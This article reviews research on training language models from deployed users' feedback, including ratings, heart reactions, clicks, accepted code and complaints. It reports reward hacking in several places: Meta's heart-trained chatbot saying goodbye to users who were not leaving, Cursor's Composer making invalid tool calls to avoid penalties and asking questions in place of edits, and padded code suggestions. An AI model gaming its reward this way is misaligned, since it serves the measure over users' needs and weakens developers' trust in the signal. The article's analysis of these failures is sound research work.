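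The model's score for matching queries rose to 68.1, compared with 63.2 for a model trained on the same log without this reward. BLEU was almost the same, at 34.5 with the reward and 34.4 without it. The behavioural signal therefore worked better than star ratings, but mostly on the measure used to build the reward. Much of its value also came from the words people had typed, which a click alone wouldn't provide.

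### Asking the user for a better reply

A chatbot can also ask a dissatisfied user what it should have said. *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) describes a small-talk chatbot built at Facebook that did this. A classifier read each user message and estimated whether the user was satisfied. If so, the system stored the message as an example of what to say at that point in a conversation, since both speakers in small talk have the same role. If not, the chatbot replied, "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?" and the system stored the user's answer.

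The researchers began with 131,438 examples from conversations between people and added 60,000 of each new kind. The classifier, trained on only 1,000 rated examples, detected dissatisfaction with an F1 score of 0.84, compared with 0.56 for a rule that asked for help whenever the chatbot was unsure of its reply. The researchers dropped ratings of 2 out of 5 to make the classifier's labels clearer, and they excluded messages that seemed dissatisfied from the examples to imitate. They did not clean the suggestions, although only about half could serve directly as replies. Others were instructions, such as "answer the question about having children!"

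The chatbot had to pick the correct reply from 20 candidates in conversations between people. Feedback helped more when other training data was scarce. The new data raised accuracy from 30.3% to 39.7% when the chatbot started with 20,000 human examples, but only from 44.7% to 46.3% when it started with all 131,438.

Training the chatbot on its own replies made it worse, even when the classifier predicted that the user had liked them. With 20,000 human examples, accuracy fell from 30.3% to 22.7%. This training method resembles copying liked answers, though the test may be unfair to it because all the correct replies come from people. The experiment also offers little guidance on hostile users, because Hancock and colleagues paid crowdworkers to chat. Some workers misunderstood the task or gave poor replies, and the researchers kept their conversations in the data.

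### Ratings from a public that includes hostile users

Meta put its chatbot BlenderBot 3 on a public website in August 2022. Users could give any message a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and a thumbs-down brought up a list of reasons. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months and used them to train a successor, BlenderBot 3x. About 31% of users gave feedback. Roughly 2.3% of the chatbot's messages received a thumbs-up and 2.2% a thumbs-down.

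Crowdworkers judged samples of these messages, with three workers judging each message. They rated 89.7% of the liked messages as good, compared with 82.5% of the unrated ones, so a thumbs-up added fairly little information. A thumbs-down was more informative, but how much more depended on the reason the user gave. The crowdworkers rated as good 38.4% of the messages that users had marked off topic and 53.2% of those marked nonsensical.

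Xu and colleagues classed a conversation as adversarial if a safety filter had flagged more than 5% of its messages. About a quarter of the conversations were adversarial. The crowdworkers approved of 80.9% of the messages that users had liked in these conversations and 91.7% in the others. This gap doesn't prove that hostile users rated dishonestly, because the chatbot's unrated messages were also worse in adversarial conversations. Xu and colleagues thought much of the hostile users' feedback was genuine.

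To clean the ratings, they trained a classifier on part of the data, compared its predictions with the remaining ratings, and removed the feedback of users who disagreed with it too often. This can exclude malicious raters, but also honest users with unusual tastes. The filtering raised a reward model's accuracy from 80.7% to 82.0%. A reward model trained on 22,928 crowdworker labels reached 88.8%, and adding the users' 94,428 cleaned ratings raised that only to 89.2%. The test favoured the crowdworkers, however, because it used only messages on which three of them had agreed.

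The reward model then labelled the whole log, and Xu and colleagues trained the chatbot to give good replies more often and bad ones less often. They first tried this on a small version of the chatbot, scoring its replies by their overlap with ones written by experts. The original chatbot scored 16.5. Training it on all the logged replies, regardless of rating, gave 16.6. Labels from a reward model trained only on users' clicks raised the score to 16.8, and labels from one that also had crowdworker and safety data raised it to 17.5. Using the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings directly lowered it to 15.2.

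For the full-size BlenderBot 3x, the team also discarded liked messages from users who had sent unsafe ones. Crowdworkers approved of 94.4% of its replies, up from 85.3% for BlenderBot 3, in a test that left out unsafe conversations. Public users gave a thumbs-up to 3.47% of its messages, up from 2.12%. These gains are large, but they come from user, crowdworker and safety data combined. The small version's ratings also improved, but its share of safe replies in the most hostile conversations fell from 64.2% to 59.8%. This drop lasted until the researchers added specific examples of when to change the subject and when not to.

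### Finding feedback in the next message

Many people who never click a button still object in writing. The headphone buyer might answer "14 days" with "No, I bought them in Germany". Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, looked for five kinds of feedback in users' follow-up messages:

- rephrasing the request
- pointing out an error and correcting it
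- pointing out an error without correcting it
- asking for clarification
- praise or thanks

Researchers manually reviewed 223 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations with 25 models, and found feedback in 77 of them. Of the 101 instances of feedback, 37 were users rephrasing their requests and only 9 were positive.

They searched the rest by giving a language model each conversation and a description of the five categories, and asking it to copy out any feedback and name its category. A script discarded results whose words didn't appear in the user's messages. When the researchers left out the descriptions and asked only for signs of satisfaction, the model returned 693 passages, none of which matched the hand-labelled feedback.

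Even with the descriptions, only 58 of the 134 instances the model flagged in the hand-labelled conversations were correct, a precision of 43%. It found about 58% of the real instances (its recall). Some of the errors were debatable. One user asked how the model worked and then whether it could run on a home computer, which could be a new question or a sign that the first answer had left something out. The method produced 173,859 instances across the whole collection, of which about 99,000 would be wrong at the same precision.

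Don-Yehiya and colleagues fine-tuned a Mistral model on 8,448 answers that users had apparently praised. GPT-4 preferred the fine-tuned model's answers to the original model's 78% of the time, compared with 75% after the same amount of training on randomly chosen conversations. The difference between the two kinds of training was 4 points with a second automatic judge and 6 with a third. The original model hadn't been trained as a chat assistant, so almost any decent conversations would have helped it.

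*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used WildChat, a collection of conversations from people who shared their logs in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. GPT-4 checked each message for nine signs of satisfaction and nine of dissatisfaction. It found at least one sign in no more than 12.8% of 148,715 conversations, and dissatisfaction was more than twice as common as satisfaction. GPT-4's agreement with human annotators was good for satisfaction (a kappa of 0.69) and moderate for dissatisfaction (0.50), similar to the agreement between people.

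For each complaint, GPT-4 summarised what the user wanted, such as shorter answers, and wrote a new answer to match. Each DPO pair used the new answer as the preferred response and the original as the rejected one. Because some users want harmful material, the instructions also required the new answer to be safe. In a second version of the data, the model being trained wrote both answers.

After training on user feedback, Microsoft's small Phi-3 model improved from 24.3% to 34.9% on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with a reference model's. But Phi-3 reached 32.5% without any user feedback when it was trained on pairs of answers to standard prompts, with GPT-4 writing both answers and picking the better one. Across three models and both versions of the user-based data, training on user feedback did between 1.2 points worse and 4.3 points better than training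 on the GPT-4 pairs. The user-based data also used prompts from WildChat, which were several times longer than the standard ones, so training on real requests could account for some of the advantage.

### When a complaint helps to write a better answer

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, separated the effect of the complaint from the effect of the prompts. They used both LMSYS and WildChat and had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the logs, write three sets of 20,000 new answers from each collection:

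1. answers to randomly chosen prompts
2. answers to prompts whose original answers had drawn a complaint, without showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint
3. answers to prompts of the same kind, with the original answer and the complaint in view

They fine-tuned two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on each set. For comparison, they used KTO to train directly on the original answers, marked good or bad according to the user's next message. GPT-4 scored the trained models on two tests. MT-Bench has 80 questions written by people, each with a follow-up. WildBench has more complex requests from real users, averaging about 500 tokens (word fragments) compared with 92 for MT-Bench.

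In each cell below, the first score is for training data from LMSYS and the second is for WildChat.

| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| KTO on good and bad marks | 6.09 / 6.15 | 3.88 / 5.08 | 21.3 / 24.3 | −18.8 / 11.7 |
| New answers, random prompts | 6.37 / 6.19 | 6.02 / 5.96 | 28.9 / 28.7 | 49.0 / 56.2 |
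| New answers, prompts with complaints | 6.53 / 6.38 | 5.87 / 5.77 | 28.7 / 28.0 | 49.0 / 51.7 |
| New answers using the complaint | 6.68 / 6.86 | 5.86 / 6.32 | 24.5 / 23.4 | 41.5 / 31.8 |

On MT-Bench, models trained on answers written using the user's complaint scored higher than models trained on answers to random prompts in three of four cases. On WildBench, they scored lower in all four cases, and Vicuna scored lower than it had before training. Training Vicuna with KTO on responses marked good or bad also lowered its WildBench score.

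Liu and colleagues suggest that training on complaints leads a model to infer what a user hasn't said. If a user asks for a chart and then complains that the vertical axis has no label, the new training example pairs the original request, which never mentioned a label, with a chart that has one. Such training may help with short, vague questions like those in MT-Bench. But WildBench requests tend to be explicit about what the user wants, and a model that adds details the user didn't request may follow them less closely.

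In a separate comparison that fits this account, a reward model compared GPT-4o-mini's answers written with and without the complaint. For LMSYS conversations, the answer that used the complaint won only 19% of the time when the reward model was given just the original request, and 48% when it was also given the complaint. Using the complaint did help in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' later repair experiment, but that experiment tested only whether the stated problem was fixed, which doesn't necessarily make the whole answer better.

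Liu and colleagues also had users' first prompts scored for qualities such as specificity, complexity and the need for problem-solving. In LMSYS, the average score was 0.31 for randomly chosen prompts, 0.23 for prompts followed by complaints and 0.18 for prompts followed by praise, so training on the praised answers would mean training on poor prompts. Many LMSYS users were testing the models, and some praised them for going along with harmful requests. In WildChat, the averages were almost equal, at 0.31, 0.32 and 0.33 respectively, but prompts that led to praise scored much higher for creativity and lower for specificity and technical accuracy.

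Prompt quality is a good reason to be careful with praise, but the damage on WildBench seems to come mainly from how the complaint changed the answer, rather than from poor prompts. On LMSYS, prompts with complaints were clearly worse than random ones, yet new answers to the two sets gave nearly identical WildBench scores. The largest loss from using complaints, 24 points for Mistral, came from WildChat, where the prompts with complaints were no worse than random ones.

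### Corrections that users make themselves

In some products, users produce the corrected answer while working. Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Echo*, used such corrections for a Tencent Cloud tool that suggests code as programmers type. The system records the text before and after the cursor when it makes a suggestion. Once the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding text, the system treats the code now between those two pieces of text as the correct answer.

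This code is often much longer than a single suggestion should be, so a language model cuts it down to the next logical piece. Another check removes invalid code, passwords, personal data and malicious patterns. About one training example in eleven has an empty answer, to teach the model when to suggest nothing. With more empty examples, the model made suggestions too rarely.

Dong and colleagues trained a model of about 7 billion parameters on 50,000 examples. Over five months, the share of suggestions accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7% among Tencent's programmers and from 25.0% to 37.6% among outside customers. The team kept changing its methods during this period and reports no randomised comparison. A tool's acceptance rate can also rise because it makes fewer or easier suggestions. This seems to explain part of the increase, because the share of all code that came from the tool rose only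 from 35.2% to 38.3%.

Still, unlike a complaint, a correction of this kind contains a complete answer, written by someone who has to make the code work. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the answer isn't always good, because programmers under pressure leave quick fixes in place.

### Do the data, the tests or the extraction explain the differences?

Much of the apparent disagreement disappears when each result is compared with that of a model that had comparable training without the feedback. The table gives one result for each method or test.

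| Result | Before training | Trained without the feedback | Trained with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreutzer and colleagues: five-star translations, BLEU | 28.4 | 34.2 | 34.4 |
| Xu and colleagues: users' clicks only, overlap with experts' replies | 16.5 | 16.6 | 16.8 |
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues: praised answers, wins over the original model | – | 75% | 78% |
| Shi and colleagues: Phi-3 with GPT-4's answers, AlpacaEval 2 | 24.3% | 32.5% | 34.9% |
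| Liu and colleagues: Vicuna with WildChat complaints, MT-Bench | 6.09 | 6.19 | 6.86 |
| Liu and colleagues: the same model, WildBench | 26.0 | 28.7 | 23.4 |

In the first four rows, the feedback adds only a little to what similar training achieves without it. In three of them, training without the feedback accounts for most of the gain. In Xu and colleagues' test, the score barely moves either way. In Liu and colleagues' results, the feedback itself has a large effect, but it raises scores on some tests and lowers them on others.

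The source of the conversations can't explain this, since Shi and colleagues also used WildChat and got mostly positive results. Clear and difficult test questions alone can't explain why complaint-based training failed either, because Shi and colleagues' models beat the alternative without user feedback in all six comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 well-defined technical questions.

Shi and colleagues reduced each complaint to a general preference and trained the model to favour one answer over another. Liu and colleagues had the new answer respond to the complaint itself and trained the model to reproduce that answer. Their method probably carries over more details specific to one conversation. The two studies also used different models and answer-writers, so the published results can't show which difference mattered.

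Extraction errors could also do more harm in Liu and colleagues' method than in training on praised conversations. If a program mistakes an ordinary message for praise, the training set gains one ordinary conversation, which Don-Yehiya and colleagues found nearly as useful as a praised one. But when a new request is mistaken for a complaint, the rewritten answer may include something the user hadn't yet asked for. In Liu and colleagues' own check, only 30% of the messages that GPT-4o-mini labelled as negative feedback were correctly labelled. Their detection figures aren't entirely consistent, since they report higher accuracy for sorting messages into positive, negative and neutral (55%) than for the easier task of separating feedback from other messages (42%). Retraining on hand-checked complaints would test this explanation, but none of these papers reports doing this.

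The teams also differ on how common feedback is. GPT-4 found it in about one in eight WildChat conversations. Liu and colleagues reviewed 34 WildChat conversations by hand and counted 30 of the second messages as feedback. Both definitions include requests to revise an answer, so GPT-4 probably applied its criteria far more strictly, although 34 conversations are too few for a reliable rate.

### What a log leaves out

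About two-thirds of the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M ended after one answer, so they contain no follow-up messages in which users could give feedback. Some of these users had what they needed and others had given up, but the log looks the same in both cases. Paid judges and reweighted ratings can only approximate what these users thought.

Logs also don't show how a user would have reacted to a different answer. eBay's system always displayed its single best translation of a title, so no shopper in the log saw an alternative. In WildFeedback and in Liu and colleagues' experiments, users' complaints led to new answers, but those users never read them. Automatic judges evaluated the answers instead. In Shi and colleagues' check, GPT-4 agreed with human evaluators 57% of the time, while the humans agreed with one another 63% of the time.

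Tencent's programmers come closest to supplying the missing alternative, because they replace suggestions they don't want with their own code. But a programmer who accepts a passable suggestion never writes their own version, so the system records its suggestion as the right answer and can train on it.

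## Evidence from live tests on users

An A/B test can show how users react to a different model, which a log of past answers can't. In the test, a company randomly assigns users to different versions of a product and compares what the groups do. Because the assignment is random, the groups should otherwise be alike, so a difference too large to be chance must come from the versions.

### Why Meta trained on hearts

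Meta ran such a test on the chatbot it had trained on heart reactions, which it calls Love reactions. Han and colleagues first looked for a signal that was common enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction. To check the link, they estimated how the reactions new users left on their first day related to retention, allowing for differences such as how many prompts each user had sent. They counted a user as retained if the user was still active 8 to 14 days after first using the chatbot.

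When the share of messages with a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds of a user staying were 1.08 times as high. The figure was 1.05 for thumbs-up and 0.93 for thumbs-down. Hearts had the strongest positive link, but it was still weak. Odds 1.08 times as high mean a 51.9% chance of staying instead of 50%. Ten percentage points is also a large difference, equal to one extra heart in every ten messages, when users leave a heart on only about one message in a thousand. The link doesn't show that getting users to send more hearts makes them stay, because people who already like a chatbot are probably more likely both to send hearts and to come back.

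The reward model was trained on a million replies, with those that got no reaction labeled as negative. On later conversations, it scored replies that got a heart above replies that didn't 85% of the time. It was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones. It gave high scores to farewells and to warm, encouraging messages, and low scores to some justified refusals, because users rarely give refusals a heart. Filtering such examples out of the training data barely helped, so the team kept them and relied on a separate safety reward.

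Another possible weakness is that the replies with and without hearts answered different prompts. Han and colleagues tested whether this matters on public data in which annotators had compared pairs of answers. They kept one answer from each pair, marked it good or bad, and trained a reward model on these single marks. It was only about 3% less accurate at picking the better of two answers than a model trained on the full pairs. Single marks can therefore work when they come from annotators' deliberate choices, but a negative label in the heart data meant only that nobody had left a heart.

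### Weighing hearts against helpfulness and safety

To keep the chatbot from being good only at getting hearts, Meta used two more reward models, one trained on what annotators found helpful and the other on what they judged unsafe. Each reward model had its own set of prompts. The chatbot wrote four answers to each prompt, and training made it more likely to give the one the reward model scored highest. A penalty kept the chatbot from moving too far from the original model.

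Han and colleagues trained three versions that differed only in the weight on hearts. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. In the live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per message, compared with baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
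| Unsafe answers to safety test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Harmless requests refused | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts per million messages rose from about 1,000 to 1,097 with the moderate version and 1,280 with the aggressive one. Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%, respectively. These percentages are hard to interpret because the reward model's helpfulness score has an arbitrary zero point. The difference between two scores is more informative, since the training treats $\sigma$ of the difference as the chance that annotators prefer the first answer. The aggressive version scored 0.25 below the baseline, which means annotators would choose the baseline's answer about 56% of the time. For the moderate version, the figure is about 52%. These are the reward model's estimates, and the users in the live test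 didn't rate helpfulness.

### More hearts and more goodbyes

The aggressive version also showed reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without serving its purpose. Users often send a heart as they leave, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to have one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye when nobody was leaving. When a user typed gibberish several times in a row, it answered each message by saying goodbye and wishing the user a good rest of the day.

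The moderate version did not repeat itself like this, and the paper lists it as free of visible reward hacking. But it said "bye" nearly three times as often as the baseline, and both versions trained on hearts asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. One high-scoring reply to an unhappy user offered a list of resources instead of the baseline's closing "What's on your mind?"

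The farewells explain little of the gain. If messages with "bye" still received hearts at twice the average rate, the extra farewells in the aggressive version would account for only about 2 of the 28 percentage points. A more cheerful tone probably mattered more. The replies were about the same length but had more exclamation marks, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

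Shorter conversations could also have raised the figure, because Han and colleagues report hearts per message rather than per user. Suppose one conversation in a hundred ends with a heart and each contains ten chatbot messages. That is one heart per 1,000 messages. If conversations have only eight chatbot messages, the rate rises 25%, to one per 800, even though users are no more pleased. A chatbot that asks fewer questions and says goodbye sooner could well shorten conversations this way, but the paper doesn't report their length.

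Han and colleagues limited reward hacking mainly by testing different weights for the heart reward and choosing a lower one. This weakens the model's incentive to say goodbye but doesn't remove it. Each reward model scored only answers to its own prompts, so an early goodbye in the heart training wasn't penalized for being unhelpful. They suggest rewarding hearts only when the answer also has a high helpfulness score. Goodbyes at the natural end of a conversation could still earn the reward, but repeated ones in the middle would not.

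### How firm Meta's figures are

Before training on hearts, Han and colleagues checked whether the reward model could predict the results of live tests. They had ten earlier versions of the chatbot answer the same 10,000 prompts. The versions' average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts that Meta had measured in A/B tests. They conclude that Meta could use the score, along with checks on facts, helpfulness and safety, to stop a release that users would like less.

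With only ten versions, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.80 to 0.99 even if the versions were independent of one another. More importantly, nobody had trained those versions to earn hearts. In ordinary versions, a high score may go with a pleasant reply, but a version trained on the score can also raise it through the reward model's mistakes. The average score rose by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one, while hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the scores come from a training set with far more hearts than real traffic, but the scores rose more than hearts did, as one would expect. The reward model still ranked the three versions correctly.

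A more basic problem is that the significance test treats every prompt as independent evidence, although Meta randomised users rather than prompts. If some people send hearts habitually, a hundred of their messages provide less evidence about the chatbot than a hundred messages from different people, so the true margin of error is wider than the calculated one.

This matters little for the 28% increase, which would stay significant at the usual 5% level unless its variance were about nine times the calculated figure. The 9.7% increase, with a p-value of 0.034, would lose significance if its variance were 17% higher than calculated. If each user sent ten prompts, a correlation of only about 0.02 between reactions from the same user would raise the variance that much. This less certain gain came from the moderate version, which the paper recommends as a healthy balance.

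### Fifteen versions of a character chatbot

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of another Meta chatbot, which plays characters that users create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team developed the first seven before the public launch in July 2024 and the other eight afterwards. They aimed to increase engagement and tested each new version in a week-long A/B test, usually with 10% of traffic in each group.

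The tests had two main measures, breadth and depth. Breadth is how regularly the average user engaged with the product during the week. Depth is the total engagement among people who engaged at all. The margins of error are based on one total per user, which avoids the problem in the heart test. Because depth leaves out everyone who did nothing, a version that attracts more casual users can lower the average depth without anyone chatting less.

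The paper's detailed results show that six of the eight post-launch versions improved both breadth and depth, although the paper states that seven did. Version 8 had slightly lower breadth, within the margin of error, and version 12 had lower depth. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth for version 14 and 19.4% in depth for version 13.

Few of these gains can be credited to users' ratings. The main reward came from annotators, who compared two replies and chose the more engaging one. The product also changed in other ways. In one test, letting the chatbot create images on request raised breadth by 1.7%.

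The team did train classifiers to predict five things users might do after a reply:

- continue the conversation within ten minutes
- react with a heart
- react with a thumbs-up
- react with a thumbs-down
- write a comment

It found that the most reliable predictions were of whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up. Even these were unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, for four reasons. Users often left a helpful clarifying question unrated and gave a thumbs-up only to the final answer, so a classifier trained on these ratings favoured long answers over questions. Thumbs-up also tended to come at the end of a conversation, among thanks and good-nights. Some uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, had very different ratios of positive to negative ratings, so a classifier could score well by recognising the topic without judging the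 reply's quality. The classifiers also relied too much on whether the user had seemed happy earlier in the conversation.

The first of these biases could help explain why the chatbot in Han and colleagues' test asked fewer questions, since users rarely give a heart to a question in the middle of a conversation. The second matches the goodbyes in the same test.

Nie and colleagues therefore gave the classifiers a smaller role. Before each new version, existing models write several replies to recent user messages. The system ranks the replies, using the classifiers' predictions alongside other scores, and keeps the best one as a training example if its score is high enough. Han and colleagues also trained on the best of several replies, but the heart model alone scored the replies to its prompts, and the process ran for about 10,000 steps. With other scores in the ranking and fewer rounds,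 a preference for goodbyes has less chance to build up. Nie and colleagues report no live test comparing results with and without the classifiers, so it's unclear whether the classifiers helped.

A separate test found that users' messages help even without ratings. The team trained two copies of the same model, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from conversations with older versions. The recent prompts gave 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. This fits the results from logged conversations, where real questions accounted for much of the gain.

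Conversations used as prompts can also pass on an unwanted style. In another experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the reward model's input so that it could not reward them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute this to the chatbot copying the style of its own earlier messages in the prompts. A developer who removes a bias from the reward may therefore have to remove it from the conversations too.

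### Which reward failed in version 12

Before version 12 was released, the reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time on prompts from user traffic, but only 43.7% of the time on prompts from internal testers. In the live test, breadth was almost unchanged, at +0.05%, and depth fell by 2.9%, with a margin of error of 2.7 points. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the chatbot towards replies that the reward model couldn't score reliably.

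The 70.7% figure doesn't show that users' thumbs caused this, because "user traffic" describes where the prompts came from. The reward model behind both figures learned from annotators' choices between replies and guided reinforcement learning. The paper describes the overall reward as a combination of this model and the user-signal classifiers, but doesn't say what weight, if any, the classifiers had in version 12. It then cites version 12 as one reason to keep user signals out of reinforcement learning. The published figures don't support that lesson. They show that annotators' judgements can also fail as a training signal when a model is optimized too strongly for them.

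The classifiers might not have caught the problem either, since their scores tended to rise from version 7 to version 12.

After this failure, the team limited the reward model's win rate to 65% and reported that later versions stayed within the limit, but version 14 reached 68.1% on user traffic. It also had the largest gain in breadth of any version. Version 11, released before the limit, had a win rate of 66.5% and an 18.2% gain in depth. Versions 11 and 14 both won clearly on internal prompts as well as user traffic, while version 12's results on the two sets disagreed. A developer might do better to watch for such disagreement than to limit the win rate, although one failed version is little evidence for any rule.

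### Accepted code

Code editors collect a signal far more often than chatbots do, because programmers accept or ignore suggestions all day. Cursor is a code editor whose Tab model predicts the programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the company trained this model on whether programmers accepted its suggestions. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If $p$ is the chance that the programmer accepts, the average reward for making a suggestion is

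$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

Cursor's model does best by making a suggestion only when the chance that the user will accept it is above 25%. Training makes suggestions with high rewards more likely and those with low rewards less likely. The training calculation works only for suggestions from the current model, so Cursor has to release each update to users before it can collect data for the next one. Each cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

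The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1%. The benefit is fewer unwanted suggestions. If the old model made 1,000 suggestions and programmers accepted 300, the new one would make 790 and they would accept about 303. They would then have about 487 unwanted suggestions to ignore instead of 700. The score under the simplified reward would more than double, from 50 to 106.

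That may be a real improvement, but training on acceptance isn't the only way to get it. GitHub reported that a November 2025 version of the edit-prediction model in Copilot, a similar coding assistant, made 24.5% fewer suggestions and had a 26.5% higher acceptance rate in an A/B test. The reinforcement learning for that line of models used a language model to judge quality, and the latest release also had better-filtered data and shorter prompts. A higher acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence that user feedback makes better training data than other sources.

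Acceptance is also an incomplete goal. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the original Copilot aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate, which can favour many short, simple suggestions. The company now also counts how many of the accepted characters programmers keep. An early version trained by reinforcement learning made its suggestions longer by padding them with comments, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary ones.

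### Hiding from a bad score

Cursor later used a similar method for Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands in response to written requests. Cursor calls the method *real-time RL*. It turns users' reactions to the current version into rewards for training the next, and a new version can come out every five hours if it passes a set of tests. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that in A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the model's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. They give no sample sizes or margins of error. Response times also fell by 10.3%, which may partly explain the drop in dissatisfied follow-ups.

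The training produced two kinds of reward hacking. One involved tool calls, the formatted requests Composer makes to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

In the second hack, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, and it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Some of these questions were probably useful, but nothing in the reward made Composer stop asking and start editing, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward.

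Meta's chatbot asked fewer questions after training on hearts, because questions rarely earned them. Composer asked more, because asking a question let it avoid a penalty, much as the Tab model can avoid one by making no suggestion. Cursor wants Tab to do this when it has no good suggestion, but a programmer who asks Composer for a change usually wants the change. For both Meta's chatbot and Composer, the number of questions depended on how the reward scored them, not on whether users needed them.

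Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to hide from real users, because people trying to finish their work notice when the model doesn't help. This is plausible for broken tool calls, but less so for a hack that users enjoy, such as an overly warm reply, because they won't complain about it. The post also says that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want, but whether it does is still in question.

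### Clicks on adverts and notifications

Clicks are common enough to train a reward model on. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model to suggest new wordings for adverts. They found older adverts that differed only in their text and trained a reward model to prefer the wording with the higher click rate. They then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to write text that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for length because the language model tended to write too much.

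For ten weeks, Meta gave 34,849 US advertisers either this model or one trained only to imitate selected adverts. The model trained on clicks raised the click rate by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3% (p = 0.0296). Unlike Han and colleagues, the researchers both randomised and analysed the test by advertiser, so they didn't treat many views of one company's adverts as independent evidence when calculating the p-value.

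The new model also led advertisers to create 18.5% more variations of their text. Meta's system tends to show the variations that perform best, so the larger selection could account for some of the extra clicks. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that clicks are a substitute for purchases, which are too rare to train on easily, and they don't report whether people were glad they clicked.

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, decided against reinforcement learning for a similar task, writing phone notifications that recommend videos. To train a reward model, Bie, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PushGen*, sent different notifications for the same video to small groups of users and recorded which had the higher click rate. Ordinary logs lack this kind of comparison, in which both texts reach users and the video stays the same. The reward model correctly predicted which notification had the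 higher click rate about 74% of the time.

The researchers explored using the reward model for reinforcement learning but saw a risk. Users click much more often when a notification contains a pop idol's name or a specific number. A model rewarded for clicks could learn to add names and numbers whether or not they appear in the video. Kuaishou therefore uses the reward model only to choose among notifications that another model has written.

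Choosing notifications this way doesn't remove the bias, since one with a false number can still be chosen. But the writing model isn't trained on these choices, so they won't lead it to produce more false numbers over time. In the live test, the click rate rose by 14.08% for the notifications that the system replaced and by 4.026% for all notifications about public videos. The number of daily users rose by 0.067%. The paper includes no live comparison with a version trained by reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show how much engagement the company gave up by not training the model that way, or how many invented details it avoided.

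Alibaba also limited the role of clicks in a shopping assistant that suggests questions for customers to ask. Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Over Clicks*, argue that an attractive suggestion may be false or impossible for the assistant to answer. Their first training examples were suggestions that customers had clicked. A language model then judged whether each suggestion was answerable, factually sound and informative. The reward was the product of these three scores, so a zero on any one made the whole reward zero. In a weighted sum, a high score could have made up for a low one.

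In the live test, chat page views were 6.81% higher and orders 8.47% higher than with another model trained by reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning models described in the paper also used the quality reward. The result therefore supports Sun and colleagues' additional training steps, but it doesn't show how a model rewarded for clicks would have done.

### What random assignment proves

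In the heart and advert tests, users or advertisers in the comparison group had a model without the extra training on reactions or clicks. Unless the increase in these signals was due to chance, the extra training caused it. In the other tests, Composer also became faster and the character chatbot learned to make images, so random assignment shows only that each new version as a whole caused the change.

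These results don't establish that users were better off. A heart can mean that someone found an answer useful, enjoyed its tone or was saying goodbye, and an A/B test counts all three the same way. Code that stays in a project is better evidence that the user got what they wanted, because the programmer had time to discover any faults, but it may also stay because nobody looked at it again. Orders show that customers found something to buy, but not whether they were happy with what arrived.

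Meta chose hearts partly because people who sent them were more likely to return. It assigned users at random in the heart test, so it could have checked whether the heart-trained versions brought more people back, but Han and colleagues report no such result. They warn that frequent goodbyes may please users in the short term but reduce longer-term engagement, and they name retention and trust as signals to explore next. Even higher retention would leave some doubt about whether the chatbot helped people, since they can also return out of habit or loneliness.

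A company could get a more direct answer by asking a random sample of users from each group, a week later, whether the advice had worked. It could also have experts check a sample of answers without knowing which version produced them. Neither method would give a chatbot a better score for saying goodbye, though some users wouldn't reply and experts may disagree with users.

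## Cases where users approved of harmful answers

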